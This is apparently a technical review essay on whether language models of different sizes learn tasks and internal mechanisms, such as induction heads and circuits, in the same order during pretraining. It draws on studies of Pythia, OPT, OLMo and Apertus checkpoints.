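*What do Language Models Learn and When?* tests abilities closer to those people want from a language model. The researchers kept all 91 tasks easy enough for a model of about a billion parameters to solve eventually. Fifty-three are simple tasks, such as copying a string, making a word plural, translating "hello" into French, naming a country's capital, adding two numbers, or checking whether a conclusion follows from a rule. Some come from a 1976 set of psychological tests for people, like memorising thirty pairs of words and numbers. The other 38 are composite tasks, most of which chain simple ones together. One turns "run" into "RUNNING", and another translates "hola" into English and spells the answer backwards.

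The researchers took about twenty checkpoints from each of ten models, roughly one every 20 billion tokens. For each task, they recorded the first checkpoint at which the model answered more than 80% of the items exactly right. They then compared the order in which each pair of models learned the tasks. Spearman's ρ averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first in every family, together with simple questions about which person a pronoun refers to. Next came changing letters to upper or lower case, then word forms, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation, and finally a long tail of harder and composite tasks.

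The study also tested whether a composite task comes after the tasks it consists of. It did in 54 of 76 cases (71%). In 19 more, the composite came before one of its components, and in three it came before both. If the order were random, the composite would come last about a third of the time, or somewhat more often allowing for ties, so the tendency is clear but has many exceptions. All three cases in which the composite came first involved picking out a first letter. The simple version of that task gives the model a whole sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composite versions give it a single word. They may therefore be different tasks that share a name, in which case the reversal is weak evidence about how skills build on each other.

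Some of the tests are so short that single onsets are unreliable. The three basic logic tasks have only 12 items each, and the answers are typically true or false. A model that guessed at random would exceed 80% on a given task about 2% of the time, and if it guessed afresh at each of twenty checkpoints, it would pass at least once about a third of the time. The researchers partly guarded against this by repeating the analysis with a stricter rule that required a model to stay above 80% for three checkpoints in a row. Under that rule the mean ρ was 0.79, so chance passes probably do not explain the agreement between models.

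In a separate analysis, the researchers averaged a model's internal activations over correct answers to each task and treated the result as that task's signature. They could then predict the learning curve of a held-out composite task from the curves of tasks with similar signatures. On average across tasks, the predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. When the researchers predicted from simple tasks alone, the mean error grew by 0.135 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, so composite tasks resemble each other in ways that their components do not explain. Because every prediction used curves from the same model, the analysis shows regularity within each run but doesn't test whether a larger model's curves can be predicted from a small one's.

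The 91 tasks include little mathematics beyond arithmetic. *From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2024), by Shubhra Mishra, Gabriel Poesia and Noah Goodman, finds that models learn mathematical skills in an order that correlates with the human curriculum, even though training presents the data in random order. This makes it less likely that the order of the training text explains the order of learning. But two models' orders could each correlate with the curriculum at 0.7 and still be unrelated, because they could depart from it in different ways. A comparison across sizes would have to correlate the models' orders with each other.

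### How agreement changes with the size gap

The average of 0.81 combines pairs of models of nearly the same size with pairs that differ thirtyfold. In the OLMo 2 family, the correlation is 0.93 between the 7B and 13B models, 0.80 between the 1B and 7B models, and 0.72 between the 1B and 13B models. The next table gives the mean of all the published correlations, grouped by how many times larger one model is than the other. The final column uses a 50% threshold instead of 80% and has 36 pairs because that analysis left out Pythia-2.8B.

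| Larger model's parameters, as a multiple of the smaller's | Pairs at 80% | Mean ρ at 80% | Range at 80% | Pairs at 50% | Mean ρ at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 | 16 | 0.88 | 0.82 to 0.93 | 16 | 0.89 |
| 2 to 5 | 14 | 0.80 | 0.72 to 0.91 | 6 | 0.87 |
| More than 5, up to 10 | 7 | 0.77 | 0.66 to 0.88 | 6 | 0.88 |
| More than 10, up to 32 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.64 to 0.84 | 8 | 0.79 |

At the 80% threshold, agreement falls steadily as the size gap widens. If this reflects a real change in the order of learning, a frontier model should agree with a 13B model less than a 1B model does, because the gap is larger. The 50% column makes this reading less certain, because agreement there is level up to a tenfold gap and falls only beyond it. Within OLMo 2, agreement at 50% is 0.89 for 1B against 7B, 0.83 for 1B against 13B and 0.87 for 7B against 13B, so the pair closest in size no longer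 agrees best.

Failed tasks may explain this. A small model that levels off at 60% on a task has learned it by the 50% threshold but not by the 80% threshold. At 80%, small models therefore have more tasks tied in last place, which makes it harder to compare their order with that of a larger model that learned those tasks at different times. Six of the eight pairs with the widest size gaps include Pythia-410M, the weakest model in the set. The other two compare the 1B OLMo 2 model with a 12B and a 13B model, and their ρ is about 0.84 at the 50% threshold, not far below the figure for models much closer in size. If this explanation is right, agreement depends more on whether both models have mastered the tasks than on the ratio of their sizes, and two strong models could agree well despite a large size gap. Pairs such as Pythia's 2.8B and 12B models, at 0.91, also fit this explanation.

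Differences between families complicate both readings. Pythia-12B and the 13B OLMo 2 model are nearly the same size but agree at only 0.83 under the 80% threshold, while the 13B model agrees at 0.93 with OLMo 3 7B, which is about half as large. Differences in training text and run length are likely reasons. Pythia's training stopped at 300 billion tokens, whereas the study followed the other models up to a trillion, so any task that takes more than 300 billion tokens to learn counts as unlearned for Pythia. Yet the 1B OLMo 2 model agrees better with Pythia-1.4B (0.92) than with the 13B OLMo 2 model (0.72), so similar strength mattered more here than a shared developer and data recipe.

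When thresholds are set relative to each model's own best score, the mean ρ falls to 0.53 at half of that score and to 0.50 at 80% of it. Between Pythia-1.4B and the 13B OLMo 2 model, ρ drops to about 0.08, which is indistinguishable from no relationship. This may be because weak models can reach relative thresholds without real competence. If so, stronger models should be affected less, because their best scores are closer to 100%. The results partly support this. The two larger OLMo 2 models and OLMo 3 7B agree with one another at about 0.70 to 0.77 under the 80% relative threshold, well above the average but well below the 0.93 they reach under the absolute one. Part of the agreement between models is therefore about which tasks are hard enough that a model fails them.

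The widest of these comparisons, between Pythia-410M and the 13B OLMo 2 model, spans about a hundredfold difference in compute, and a 6,000-fold gap remains to the Grok 4 estimate. The tasks would also be less useful at frontier scale because the researchers chose ones that a billion-parameter model can learn. A frontier model would probably master most of them within the first few tens of billions of tokens. With checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart, most of its onsets would fall at the same one or two checkpoints, leaving almost no order to correlate.

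### Up to 175 billion parameters

Xia and colleagues compared the widest range of sizes. Their six OPT models were trained on the same data, with the same tokenizer, for 300 billion tokens, of which 180 billion were distinct and the rest repeats. This removes the differences between model families that affect the comparison of the 91 tasks. The models differ mainly in size, though their learning rates and batch sizes also vary.

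The researchers first looked at individual predictions. At every checkpoint, they measured the perplexity of about 100,000 tokens from 50 books in the validation data, each given the text before it. They then fitted a straight line to each token's perplexity from some point in training onward, such as 10% of the way through. They classified a token as rising if the line had a statistically significant upward slope, meaning that the model was getting worse at predicting it, and as falling if the slope was significantly downward, meaning that the model was still learning it. If neither held and the first and last values were both within 5% of the average, they classified the token as stagnant, which they took to mean that the model had already learned it.

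Stagnant tokens were mostly prepositions, determiners, punctuation and the later pieces of split words. These are the easiest parts of a text to predict, and learning them early fits the n-gram stages that Michaelov and colleagues later found in Pythia. As training went on, more tokens became stagnant at every model size.

Every model had some rising tokens. The larger models also got worse at first on the tokens that rose in the 1.3B model, but then improved on them again, which is a form of double descent. A set of tokens that rose in the 175B model rose in the 13B and 30B models only at the end of training. Xia and colleagues interpret this as a kind of learning that begins at a particular level of compute, whatever the model's size. They found nothing that these tokens had in common, such as their part of speech or position in the text, and could not say whether the effect comes from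 the data, the training objective or the optimiser.

The same curves, plotted against validation perplexity, largely overlapped across model sizes, so a small model and a large one with the same overall perplexity made similar predictions on the same group of tokens. The exception was the group whose curve rose in the 1.3B model. That model kept getting worse at these tokens as its overall perplexity improved, while the larger models shared a curve that rose and then fell.

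The results for whole tasks were similar. The researchers tested every checkpoint on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, with two solved examples in each prompt. Average accuracy followed validation perplexity closely, and the curves for the different model sizes again overlapped. The curves separated when accuracy was plotted against compute or training tokens. Smaller models generally scored higher for the same compute, apart from the 125M model, while larger models scored higher for the same number of tokens.

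Xia and colleagues also looked separately at six tasks on which performance stays low until models reach a certain size and then jumps. During training, accuracy on these tasks rose gradually, and it rose fastest as validation perplexity fell below 8. From results like these, Xia and colleagues concluded that models of every size learn in the same order.

There is good evidence that models of different sizes make similar predictions at the same loss, but weaker evidence that they learn particular skills in the same order. The researchers didn't rank the tasks by when models began to learn them or calculate a rank correlation. An average over 74 tasks can follow the same curve in two models even if each learns the tasks in a different order, and the paper acknowledges that averages may hide patterns in single tasks. The researchers also plotted separate curves for 18 tasks, which lined up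 reasonably well across sizes but swung widely between checkpoints. Multiple-choice questions are also close to the training objective, since the model only has to give the right option the highest probability. The paper doesn't test whether skills that require writing a long answer follow perplexity in the same way.

The token results are also incomplete, because only about 60% of tokens fell into one of the three classes. The rest fluctuated too much to classify, and their average trends differed between model sizes. After 10% of training, the trend rose and fell slightly in the three smallest models but stayed steady or fell in the others. Keeping only the tokens with clean trends therefore probably overstates how much the models agree over the text as a whole. Using a single data source makes the comparison clean, but it also limits how widely the results apply. Xia and colleagues caution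 that the link between perplexity and task performance could be harder to see among models trained on different text or with different designs, including mixture-of-experts models. Frontier runs probably differ from OPT in both ways.

The study also produced text that contradicts the single-loss account. The researchers first looked for passages to which a small model assigns a higher probability than a large one does, but found none. Larger models were better even at predicting passages in which every word had been replaced with a random one, probably because they recognize sooner that the context is noise. The researchers then generated passages by subtracting the 30B model's probability for each possible next token from the 125M model's, and using the difference to choose the token. The results were fluent and grammatical but made little sense. In one, the narrator wakes her husband only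 to find that she is still asleep. Perplexity on these passages rose with model size across all six sizes, although only two of the models were used to generate them. GPT-Neo, a family of models trained on the Pile, showed the same trend.

All the models seem to have passed through a stage in which such text became more probable. The 125M model stayed in that stage, with its perplexity on the passages falling until the end of training. The 1.3B model's perplexity fell at first and then rose, and the larger models' perplexity rose. The researchers plotted these curves against validation perplexity and found that they did not overlap, so two models with the same overall loss can still assign quite different probabilities to the same passage. A list of when each skill first appears would miss this change, because the models are losing a tendency rather than gaining a skill. The 125M model shows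 no sign of the change, and a frontier model could likewise drop habits that every open model still has at the end of training.

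## Do internal mechanisms form at the same point in training at every size?

Small and large models that agree on tests may still form different internal mechanisms, or form the same ones at different points in training. The mechanism researchers have studied most closely is the induction head, which lets a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text.

### How an induction head works

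For each position in the text, an attention head compares that position's query vector with the key vector of every earlier position, and copies information from the positions where the two match well. Suppose a story mentions "Ms Varga" and another "Ms" appears several sentences later. The network uses two heads in different layers to predict "Varga" from the earlier mention.

In the earlier layer, a previous-token head adds to each token's vector a record of the token just before it, so the vector for "Varga" now includes a record of "Ms". In a later layer, the induction head forms its query from the second "Ms". The key for "Varga" contains the record of "Ms", so the two match, and the head copies "Varga" and raises its probability as the next token. The same steps work for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. A one-layer network can't do this because no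 earlier layer has added the record, so the key for "Varga" depends on "Varga" alone.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour when a model reads a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time, and must make that token more probable. More than one mechanism can meet this definition. In GPT-2, the researchers saw signs of a second mechanism, in which one head finds the earlier copy of the current token and passes on its position, and another head attends to the position after it. This mechanism needs position information that many model designs don't store in the same way, so two models can both have induction heads after the same number of training tokens and still compute the result differently.

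When induction heads form, the loss briefly falls faster before flattening again, which leaves a small bump in the loss curve. According to Olsson and colleagues, the curve bends this way nowhere else in training. The loss is an average over a great many tokens, so a skill such as arithmetic hardly affects it, but repetition is common enough in ordinary text for induction heads to make a visible difference.

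Predictions for single words show the same change. Olsson and colleagues compared models from before and after the bump on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The later models were better at finishing the name "Dursleys" after it had already appeared. They were worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" came before "Dursley".

### The transition from one layer to forty

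Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, each trained once. The smallest had one to six layers. Some of these used only attention, and others also had MLPs, which process each token's vector separately. The largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

They measured in-context learning as the difference between the model's loss on the 50th token of a passage and its loss on the 500th. A model that uses the earlier text well should predict the later token more easily. In every model with more than one layer, this difference was below 0.15 nats early in training, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for the large models came 1% to 2% of the way through training. Small and large models ended with about the same difference in loss.

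The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is strongest in the smallest models. Olsson and colleagues removed individual heads from trained models and measured how much in-context learning was left. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads took away almost all of it. This result is easy to interpret because in-context learning in these models is essentially the sum of each head's contribution. In small models with MLPs, heads and MLPs could produce some in-context learning together, so the same test gives only suggestive evidence of how much the heads account for.

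In a second experiment, the researchers let each head blend a token's key with the previous token's key, in a learned proportion. This builds the previous-token step into every head, so a single layer is enough for induction. With this change, one-layer models, which normally gain little in-context learning, acquired it, and deeper models did so earlier than usual. Olsson and colleagues rate this as weak evidence for large models, where the change made less difference.

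They removed no heads from the full-scale models, so the evidence there is mostly that the two changes happen together. With only about 15 checkpoints per large model, two events can easily seem to coincide. A third development could also cause both. The bump might mark the point at which a network first learns to combine heads across layers, which would produce induction heads and other useful combinations at once. Larger models have more heads available for those other combinations, so induction heads could account for a smaller share of in-context learning as models grow.

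As evidence that their result extends to large models, Olsson and colleagues point out that small and large models show the same bump, similar amounts of in-context learning and similar paths through training. They also found heads in the 13B model that pass the strict copying test but do more than copy. One of them, given a sentence in English, French and German, attends to the matching word in the earlier language.

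A constant score of 0.4 nats is limited evidence that the underlying mechanisms are the same, because the score is the difference between two losses that both improve with training. Keeping the gap at 0.4 nats probably takes more skill when the 50th token is already easy to predict, and mechanisms other than induction heads may provide that extra skill. For this reason, Olsson and colleagues are more confident that induction heads explain in-context learning at the bump than at the end of training. The score also measures something different from the ability to do a task from a few worked examples, which later work attributes to another set of heads, called function vector heads.

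### Circuits in Pythia up to 2.8 billion parameters

Tigges and colleagues looked for whole circuits, not just one kind of head. Besides naming who received the drink, they tested whether a model picks a pronoun that fits a name, makes a verb agree with its subject after a phrase like "The keys on the cabinet", and completes a war's end date with a year later than its start.

To find a circuit, the researchers paired each prompt with a corrupted one that calls for a different answer, for example by swapping which person hands over the drink. For every connection between components, they estimated how much the model's performance would drop if that connection carried the signal from the corrupted prompt. They then ranked the connections and searched for the smallest set that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all other connections carried the corrupted signal. They repeated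 this at checkpoints throughout training, for Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

Induction heads appeared in most models soon after 2 billion tokens. Successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", formed at about the same time, and the models gained the ability to choose a later year immediately afterwards. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name in the drink task, formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models learned that task. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the probability of names already mentioned, formed over a similar period, but their speed of formation and strength varied between models.

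These token counts are coarse because Pythia's checkpoints in this period fall at 1.1, 2.1, 4.2, 6.3 and 8.4 billion tokens. Two models whose induction heads formed at 1.2 and 2 billion tokens would look identical. The window for name-mover heads spans a fourfold difference in tokens, so "the same point in training" here means the same small part of a long run. Tigges and colleagues also scaled the score for each kind of head across a model's own checkpoints, so the curves show when the behaviour developed in each model but are less useful for comparing its strength between models.

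The parts of a circuit kept changing after it formed. In the 160M model, one head began acting as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Late in training, another head took over from the main successor head. Performance on the tasks did not drop. For the drink task, the researchers broke the algorithm into three steps and measured how much of the model's performance each step explained. The scores generally stayed above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly produce the answer, and didn't shift sharply when individual heads changed roles.

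The same three steps also explained much of the performance of larger Pythia models, but the larger models' circuits had duplicate-token heads, which detect that a name has occurred twice, and the 160M circuit did not. The correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 across the four tasks. The 70M model did not learn the drink task.

The least tidy result is that the 6.9B and 12B models learned the drink task more slowly, with curves more like that of the 160M model. Tigges and colleagues saw a similar pattern on SciQ, a harder set of science questions. They suggest that the necessary heads can form only so fast, which limits how fast any model can learn the task. That might explain why extra size stops helping, but it doesn't obviously explain why extra size would slow learning.

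The explanation is also untested in the 6.9B and 12B models, where it matters most, because the researchers left them out of the circuit search to limit the computation required. The study therefore doesn't show whether those models formed name-mover heads late, formed them on time but made little use of them, or solved the task another way. The largest model whose circuits they traced took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the Grok 4 estimate. Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks, which small models can't do, allow a wider range of algorithms and may show different trends.

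### How batch size and context length move the onset

All the Pythia models trained on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. A comparison within Pythia therefore can't show whether induction heads form after a fixed number of tokens in general or only under this training recipe. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) varied the recipe to find out.

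They trained GPT-2-style models of 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text. They varied the batch from 4 to 512 sequences and the context length (the number of tokens in each sequence) from 4 to 2,048, and added six Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. To date the onset, they drew three straight segments through each model's induction score, one for the flat start, one for the rise and one for the plateau, and took the point where the rise begins. Models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads. For the other 35 models, a simple formula fitted the onsets well:

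onset in steps = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Here B is the number of sequences in a batch, C is the context length, and T is a constant, e^13.26 or about 574,000. Each step covers B × C tokens, so multiplying by that gives the onset on the token clock:

onset in tokens = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Doubling the batch cuts the number of steps before onset by about 23% but raises the number of tokens by about 55%, because each update becomes a little more effective, but not twice as effective. The next table applies the formula to several recipes. The last row is an extrapolation, since the data stop at about 2 million tokens per step.

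| Batch (sequences) | Context (tokens) | Tokens per step | Predicted onset, steps | Predicted onset, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 | 2,000 | 10,200 | 21 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 16,000 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 520,000 | 780 | 0.41 billion |
| 1,024 (Pythia) | 2,048 | 2.1 million | 390 | 0.82 billion |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 17 million | 150 | 2.6 billion |

Within the tested range, the training recipe changes the number of tokens before onset by a factor of about 40. For Pythia, the formula puts the onset at 0.8 billion tokens, well before the 2 billion that Tigges and colleagues report. Both figures can be right, because the formula gives the start of the rise and Pythia has no checkpoint between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens.

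Model size had no detectable effect on when induction heads formed. Aoyama and colleagues included size in a first version of the regression, and its exponent was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.13 to 0.13, where zero means no effect. At either end of that interval, a model a thousand times larger would form induction heads about 2.4 times earlier or later. When the researchers dated the onset by how highly the model ranks the correct token, the interval was wider, and at its upper end a thousandfold increase in size would delay the onset almost tenfold. So the data rule out a strong effect of size by the main measure, but not a moderate one that would matter when extrapolating to much larger models.

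The evidence is also uneven across sizes. The paper describes its range as three orders of magnitude, but 50 million to 7 billion parameters is a factor of about 140. Every model above 350 million parameters is from Pythia and uses the same recipe, so no experiment tested whether the batch and context exponents hold for large models. Aoyama and colleagues list the need to test larger models as a limitation, though they expect a similar trend. Onsets matched closely across three random seeds for each of six recipes, so the results in small models are unlikely to be due to chance.

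Apertus-70B is an example of a larger run. It trained on 15 trillion tokens over 1.1 million steps, an average of about 14 million tokens a step, which is 6.5 times as many as Pythia. The formula would put the onset at about 1.7 billion tokens if all of that increase came from longer contexts, and at about 2.7 billion if it all came from larger batches. Aoyama and colleagues also suspect that very large batches eventually stop improving the updates, at which point the onset would settle at a fixed number of steps. If that number were Pythia's 390, Apertus-70B would form induction heads after about 5 billion tokens. These figures are rough, and the choice of tokenizer adds to the uncertainty because vocabulary size probably affects the onset too.

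Even the latest of these estimates falls within the first 0.04% of Apertus's training run, so most public checkpoints would come too late to show the mechanism forming. Aoyama and colleagues point out that the first checkpoint of the original OLMo models after the start of training was saved at 4 billion tokens.

A shift of a few billion tokens could still change the learning order if other mechanisms shift by different amounts. Michaelov and colleagues traced n-gram stages in training, and models that saw fewer tokens per step than Pythia generally reached those stages in fewer steps. Induction heads, by contrast, take more steps to form when batches are smaller. The n-gram comparison is between model families that differ in other ways, so it is weak evidence that changing the batch size could reverse the order of two early events.

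Whether induction heads form at all depends on the training text. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial text, varying how often the first token of an earlier pair reappeared and how often the same second token then followed it. Below a certain boundary in these two quantities, no induction heads formed, and the second quantity mattered more than the first. A head that relies on the earlier pair is of little use if that pair poorly predicts what comes next.

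In natural text, a larger share of passages with repeated pairs made induction heads stronger but did not significantly change when they formed. With few settings to compare, that test could have missed a modest shift. Frontier developers train on more code and synthetic text than these experiments, which used web data, so their models' induction heads could differ in strength even if they formed at the same point in training. The effect of context length may also vary. In an artificial recall task, other researchers found that longer contexts delayed the onset, probably because the model had more distracting tokens to search through.

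### The shape of internal representations

A different approach ignores individual heads and measures how many dimensions a model uses to represent a set of inputs. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, used a measure called RankMe. It takes the vectors that a layer produces for a set of prompts, works out how the variation among them divides between independent directions, and converts this into an effective number of dimensions:

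RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of direction i (its singular value divided by the sum of all of them). If all the variation lies along one direction, RankMe is 1. If it is spread equally over ten, RankMe is 10.

Billa applied the measure to Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, on seven sets of prompts that included grammar, arithmetic, factual recall and in-context learning. In all three models, RankMe fell by 50% to 90% from its starting value, reached its lowest point between steps 32 and 256, then partly recovered. The lowest point therefore comes before 0.6 billion tokens, which is earlier than the formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts induction heads will begin to form in Pythia.

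When Billa ranked the seven prompt sets by RankMe, the 160M and 410M models gave the same order (ρ = 1.0), and the 160M and 2.8B models gave the same order except for one swap of neighbours (ρ = 0.964). The lowest values were also fairly similar. For six of the seven sets, the 2.8B model's lowest value differed from the 160M model's by 4% to 22%. The difference was 41% for in-context learning, probably because its value was so small to begin with.

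These correlations describe which prompts occupy more dimensions, not which skills the models learn first, so they aren't evidence of a shared learning order. They may not reflect much of what the models learned, either. The correlation between the 160M and 2.8B models exceeded 0.92 at 71 of 72 checkpoints throughout training, so the order was already in place when the models had learned very little. Every model read the same sets of 16 to 200 prompts. RankMe can't exceed the number of vectors it summarises, so part of the stable order may come from the test sets themselves.

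Billa also trained six small models, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight algorithmic tasks, and these results do concern learning order. For the middle level of difficulty, the table gives the step at which each of three models first reached 50% accuracy and stayed there for three checkpoints.

| Task | 405K model | 7.4M model | 151M model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two numbers | 400 | 300 | 100 |
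| Copying | 700 | 400 | 400 |
| Reversing | 700 | 400 | 400 |
| Sorting | 1,100 | 900 | 500 |
| Parity (whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones) | 900 | 3,700 | 900 |
| Addition | 5,700 | 3,900 | 2,600 |
| Multiplication | 6,900 | 4,700 | 3,400 |
| Modular arithmetic | 6,500 | 5,000 | 3,500 |

The 7.4M and 151M models learned the tasks in exactly the same order, which correlates with the 405K model's order at a ρ of about 0.95. The order held even though the 7.4M model took four times as many steps as the other two to learn parity, which would look like a clear difference if only timing were compared. As with the 91 tasks in the previous section, much of the agreement comes from a gap between easy and hard tasks, since all three kinds of arithmetic come last. Multiplication and modular arithmetic are in the opposite order in the 405K model.

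Billa's larger claim is that RankMe falls and recovers before a model acquires a hard skill, so researchers could use a small model to predict what a large run will learn. On Pythia, Billa tested this with puzzles that require putting several items in order. The 2.8B model solved none of them through step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end of training. Its RankMe on these prompts had reached its minimum at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000, which Billa counts as roughly 49,000 steps of advance warning.

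The 410M model went through the same fall and recovery, with a similar minimum (6.8, against 7.8 in the larger model). Its accuracy on the puzzles peaked at 28% at step 100,000 and then dropped to 4%. The early signal was therefore nearly the same in both models, but only the larger one learned the task. Billa says that the measure can't predict when a skill will appear relative to other skills, and these two models suggest that it can't reliably predict whether the skill will appear either.

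## Where does training unfold differently in larger models?

Training in larger models does not always follow the pattern seen in smaller ones. Pythia's 6.9B and 12B models learned the drink task more slowly than mid-sized models did, OPT models of different sizes diverged on generated nonsense, and some trends among small models reverse at larger sizes. Size may not be the only cause, because larger models often also differ in training text, batch size or optimiser settings.

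### Later stages that small models miss

In the mildest cases, small and large models go through the same stages, but the small ones reach them later or never reach some of them. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) estimates how much different training examples contribute to a model at each point in training, for six sizes of Pythia. The pattern was broadly similar at every size, but several changes that came midway through training in the larger models came later in the smaller ones. The Pythia models share their training data and schedule, so size is the likely cause of the delay.

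*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) finds that the 1B OLMo 2 model never learned one skill that the 7B model did, although it trained on just as many tokens. The paper tests checkpoints of both models on prompts that pair examples with labels. In some prompts two labels appear twice each, and in others four labels appear once each. Both models could copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint tested. Next they learned to withhold a label when none had repeated. The 1B model learned this between 315 and 839 billion tokens, while the 7B model had largely learned it by 42 billion. The last step, which only the 7B model reached, was to find the right label from the class of the example. It did this by 630 billion tokens, with 67% accuracy on thirty prompts.

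The 1B checkpoints alone would show the correct order but not its last stage. Model size is again the likely cause. The 7B run used twice as many tokens per step, but that difference seems too small to explain a more than sevenfold gap in when the models learned to withhold a label.

### Tests with a tempting wrong answer

In both of those cases, a model keeps what it has learned. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* that this often isn't true when a prompt also offers an easy wrong answer. They tested checkpoints of OLMo 3 (7B and 32B) and Apertus (8B and 70B) on six kinds of prompt. In most of these, a shallow pattern and the real task lead to different answers.

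| Test | What the prompt contains | Shallow answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Reviews with praise labelled negative and criticism labelled positive, then a favourable review | Positive | Negative |
| Repeated answer | Equations that all have the answer 83, then one that doesn't | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answers | Subtractions and additions with the answers 1, 2 and 3, then 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
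| Plausible claims | Obviously true and obviously false claims, then a surprising truth, such as that a day on Mercury outlasts its year | False | True |
| Intuitive answer | A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball | $0.10 for the ball | $0.05 |
| Persona | About 90 to 100 facts about an unnamed historical figure, then a question such as who the person's doctor was | None set in advance | The doctor's name |

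The clearest swing came on the successive-answers test, whose full prompts contain 32 worked examples. OLMo 3 32B answered 81% of the questions correctly after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The drop and recovery took at most 40 billion tokens, less than 1% of the model's pretraining. The test has 494 questions, so chance differences in which questions were chosen would move the score by only about two points. Wen and colleagues call such switches mode-hopping and report them in both families, on all six tests, and after trillions of tokens.

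The persona test gives weaker evidence. From 2 trillion tokens onward, the 32B model named one figure, Hitler, about 90% of the time, yet its accuracy on follow-up questions swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. The test has only five questions per figure, each asked 200 times. Each question therefore counts for 20 percentage points, so changed answers to four of them would account for the swing.

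### What the controls rule out

Unstable scoring could produce such swings on any test, so Wen and colleagues also tested the models on ten ordinary datasets, including sentiment, mathematics and general knowledge questions. Accuracy on these was stable throughout pretraining. On all but the persona test, they also compared the probabilities of the candidate answers, so a model could not fail just by phrasing its answer badly.

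All-or-nothing scoring can also make gradual change look sudden, because a small shift in probability can turn a wrong answer into a right one. The researchers therefore plotted the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one, and the swings remained. This measure is smoother than accuracy, but it can still exaggerate changes. If a model's log odds between two answers move from +2 to −2, the difference in probability goes from about 0.76 to −0.76. Plotting the log odds would better show whether the model had lost its ability to do the task or had only shifted from slightly favouring one answer to slightly favouring the other.

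Another possibility is that the weights jitter from step to step. The researchers loaded an intermediate 32B checkpoint with the saved state of its optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) and trained it for one more step on random pretraining text. Its answers hardly changed, even at a large learning rate. Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. These results make step-to-step jitter unlikely, but neighbouring checkpoints are thousands of steps apart, so slower drift in both directions remains possible.

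The four random seeds behind each score vary the worked examples in the prompt. Each model size has only one training run, so we don't know whether a second OLMo 3 32B would also fail at 2.19 trillion tokens. Earlier work suggests that some sudden changes repeat across runs. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* followed a million tokens through five pretraining runs and found that the overall loss fell smoothly while the loss on individual tokens jumped abruptly. Many of these jumps were consistent between runs. Nobody appears to have published a replication of Wen and colleagues' work or a reply to it.

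### Small models often keep the shallow answer

On several tests, the smaller model never gets past the shallow pattern. When film reviews from one dataset had flipped labels, the small models stayed below 50% throughout pretraining, while the large ones often followed the new labels. OLMo 3 7B stayed near 0% on counting letters when every worked example had the same answer. It also mostly gave the intuitive answer to the bat-and-ball question, while the 32B model began to alternate between that answer and the correct one after enough pretraining.

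Wen and colleagues conclude that greater size reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since large models show the same swings on harder tasks. Data is unlikely to explain the difference between small and large models, because the two sizes in each family come from the same developer and were trained on similar text, and the pattern appears in both families. But the effect of size is hard to separate from that of compute. By the rule of six, the 7B model's whole run of 5.9 trillion tokens took as much compute as the first 1.3 trillion tokens of the 32B run. The 32B model's swing at 2.2 trillion tokens therefore came after more compute than the 7B model ever used.

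When Wen and colleagues plotted accuracy against compute instead of tokens, the large models showed no advantage. Accuracy may depend on compute, in which case the small models needed longer runs. Or the benefit of a larger model may be offset by the smaller model's extra training text, since at equal compute the 7B model has seen more than four times as many tokens as the 32B model. A much longer run of the 7B model would help distinguish these explanations, but OLMo 3 does not include one.

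### Competition for capacity

Wen and colleagues explain the swings as competition for a limited number of parameters. Shallow circuits, such as the induction heads that can copy a repeated answer, form early. Circuits that carry out the real task form later and have to share the network with them. The text the model sees in each stretch of training may then determine which kind dominates.

An experiment on the successive-answers test provides evidence for the role of data. The researchers found stretches of pretraining text after which the 32B model had done better or worse in the original run, then continued training an intermediate checkpoint on one kind or the other. The model settled on either the shallow pattern or the correct arithmetic, depending on the selection, while with randomly chosen text the swings continued. This shows that data can push the model either way, at least on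 one test and from one starting point, but not that a shortage of parameters causes the instability.

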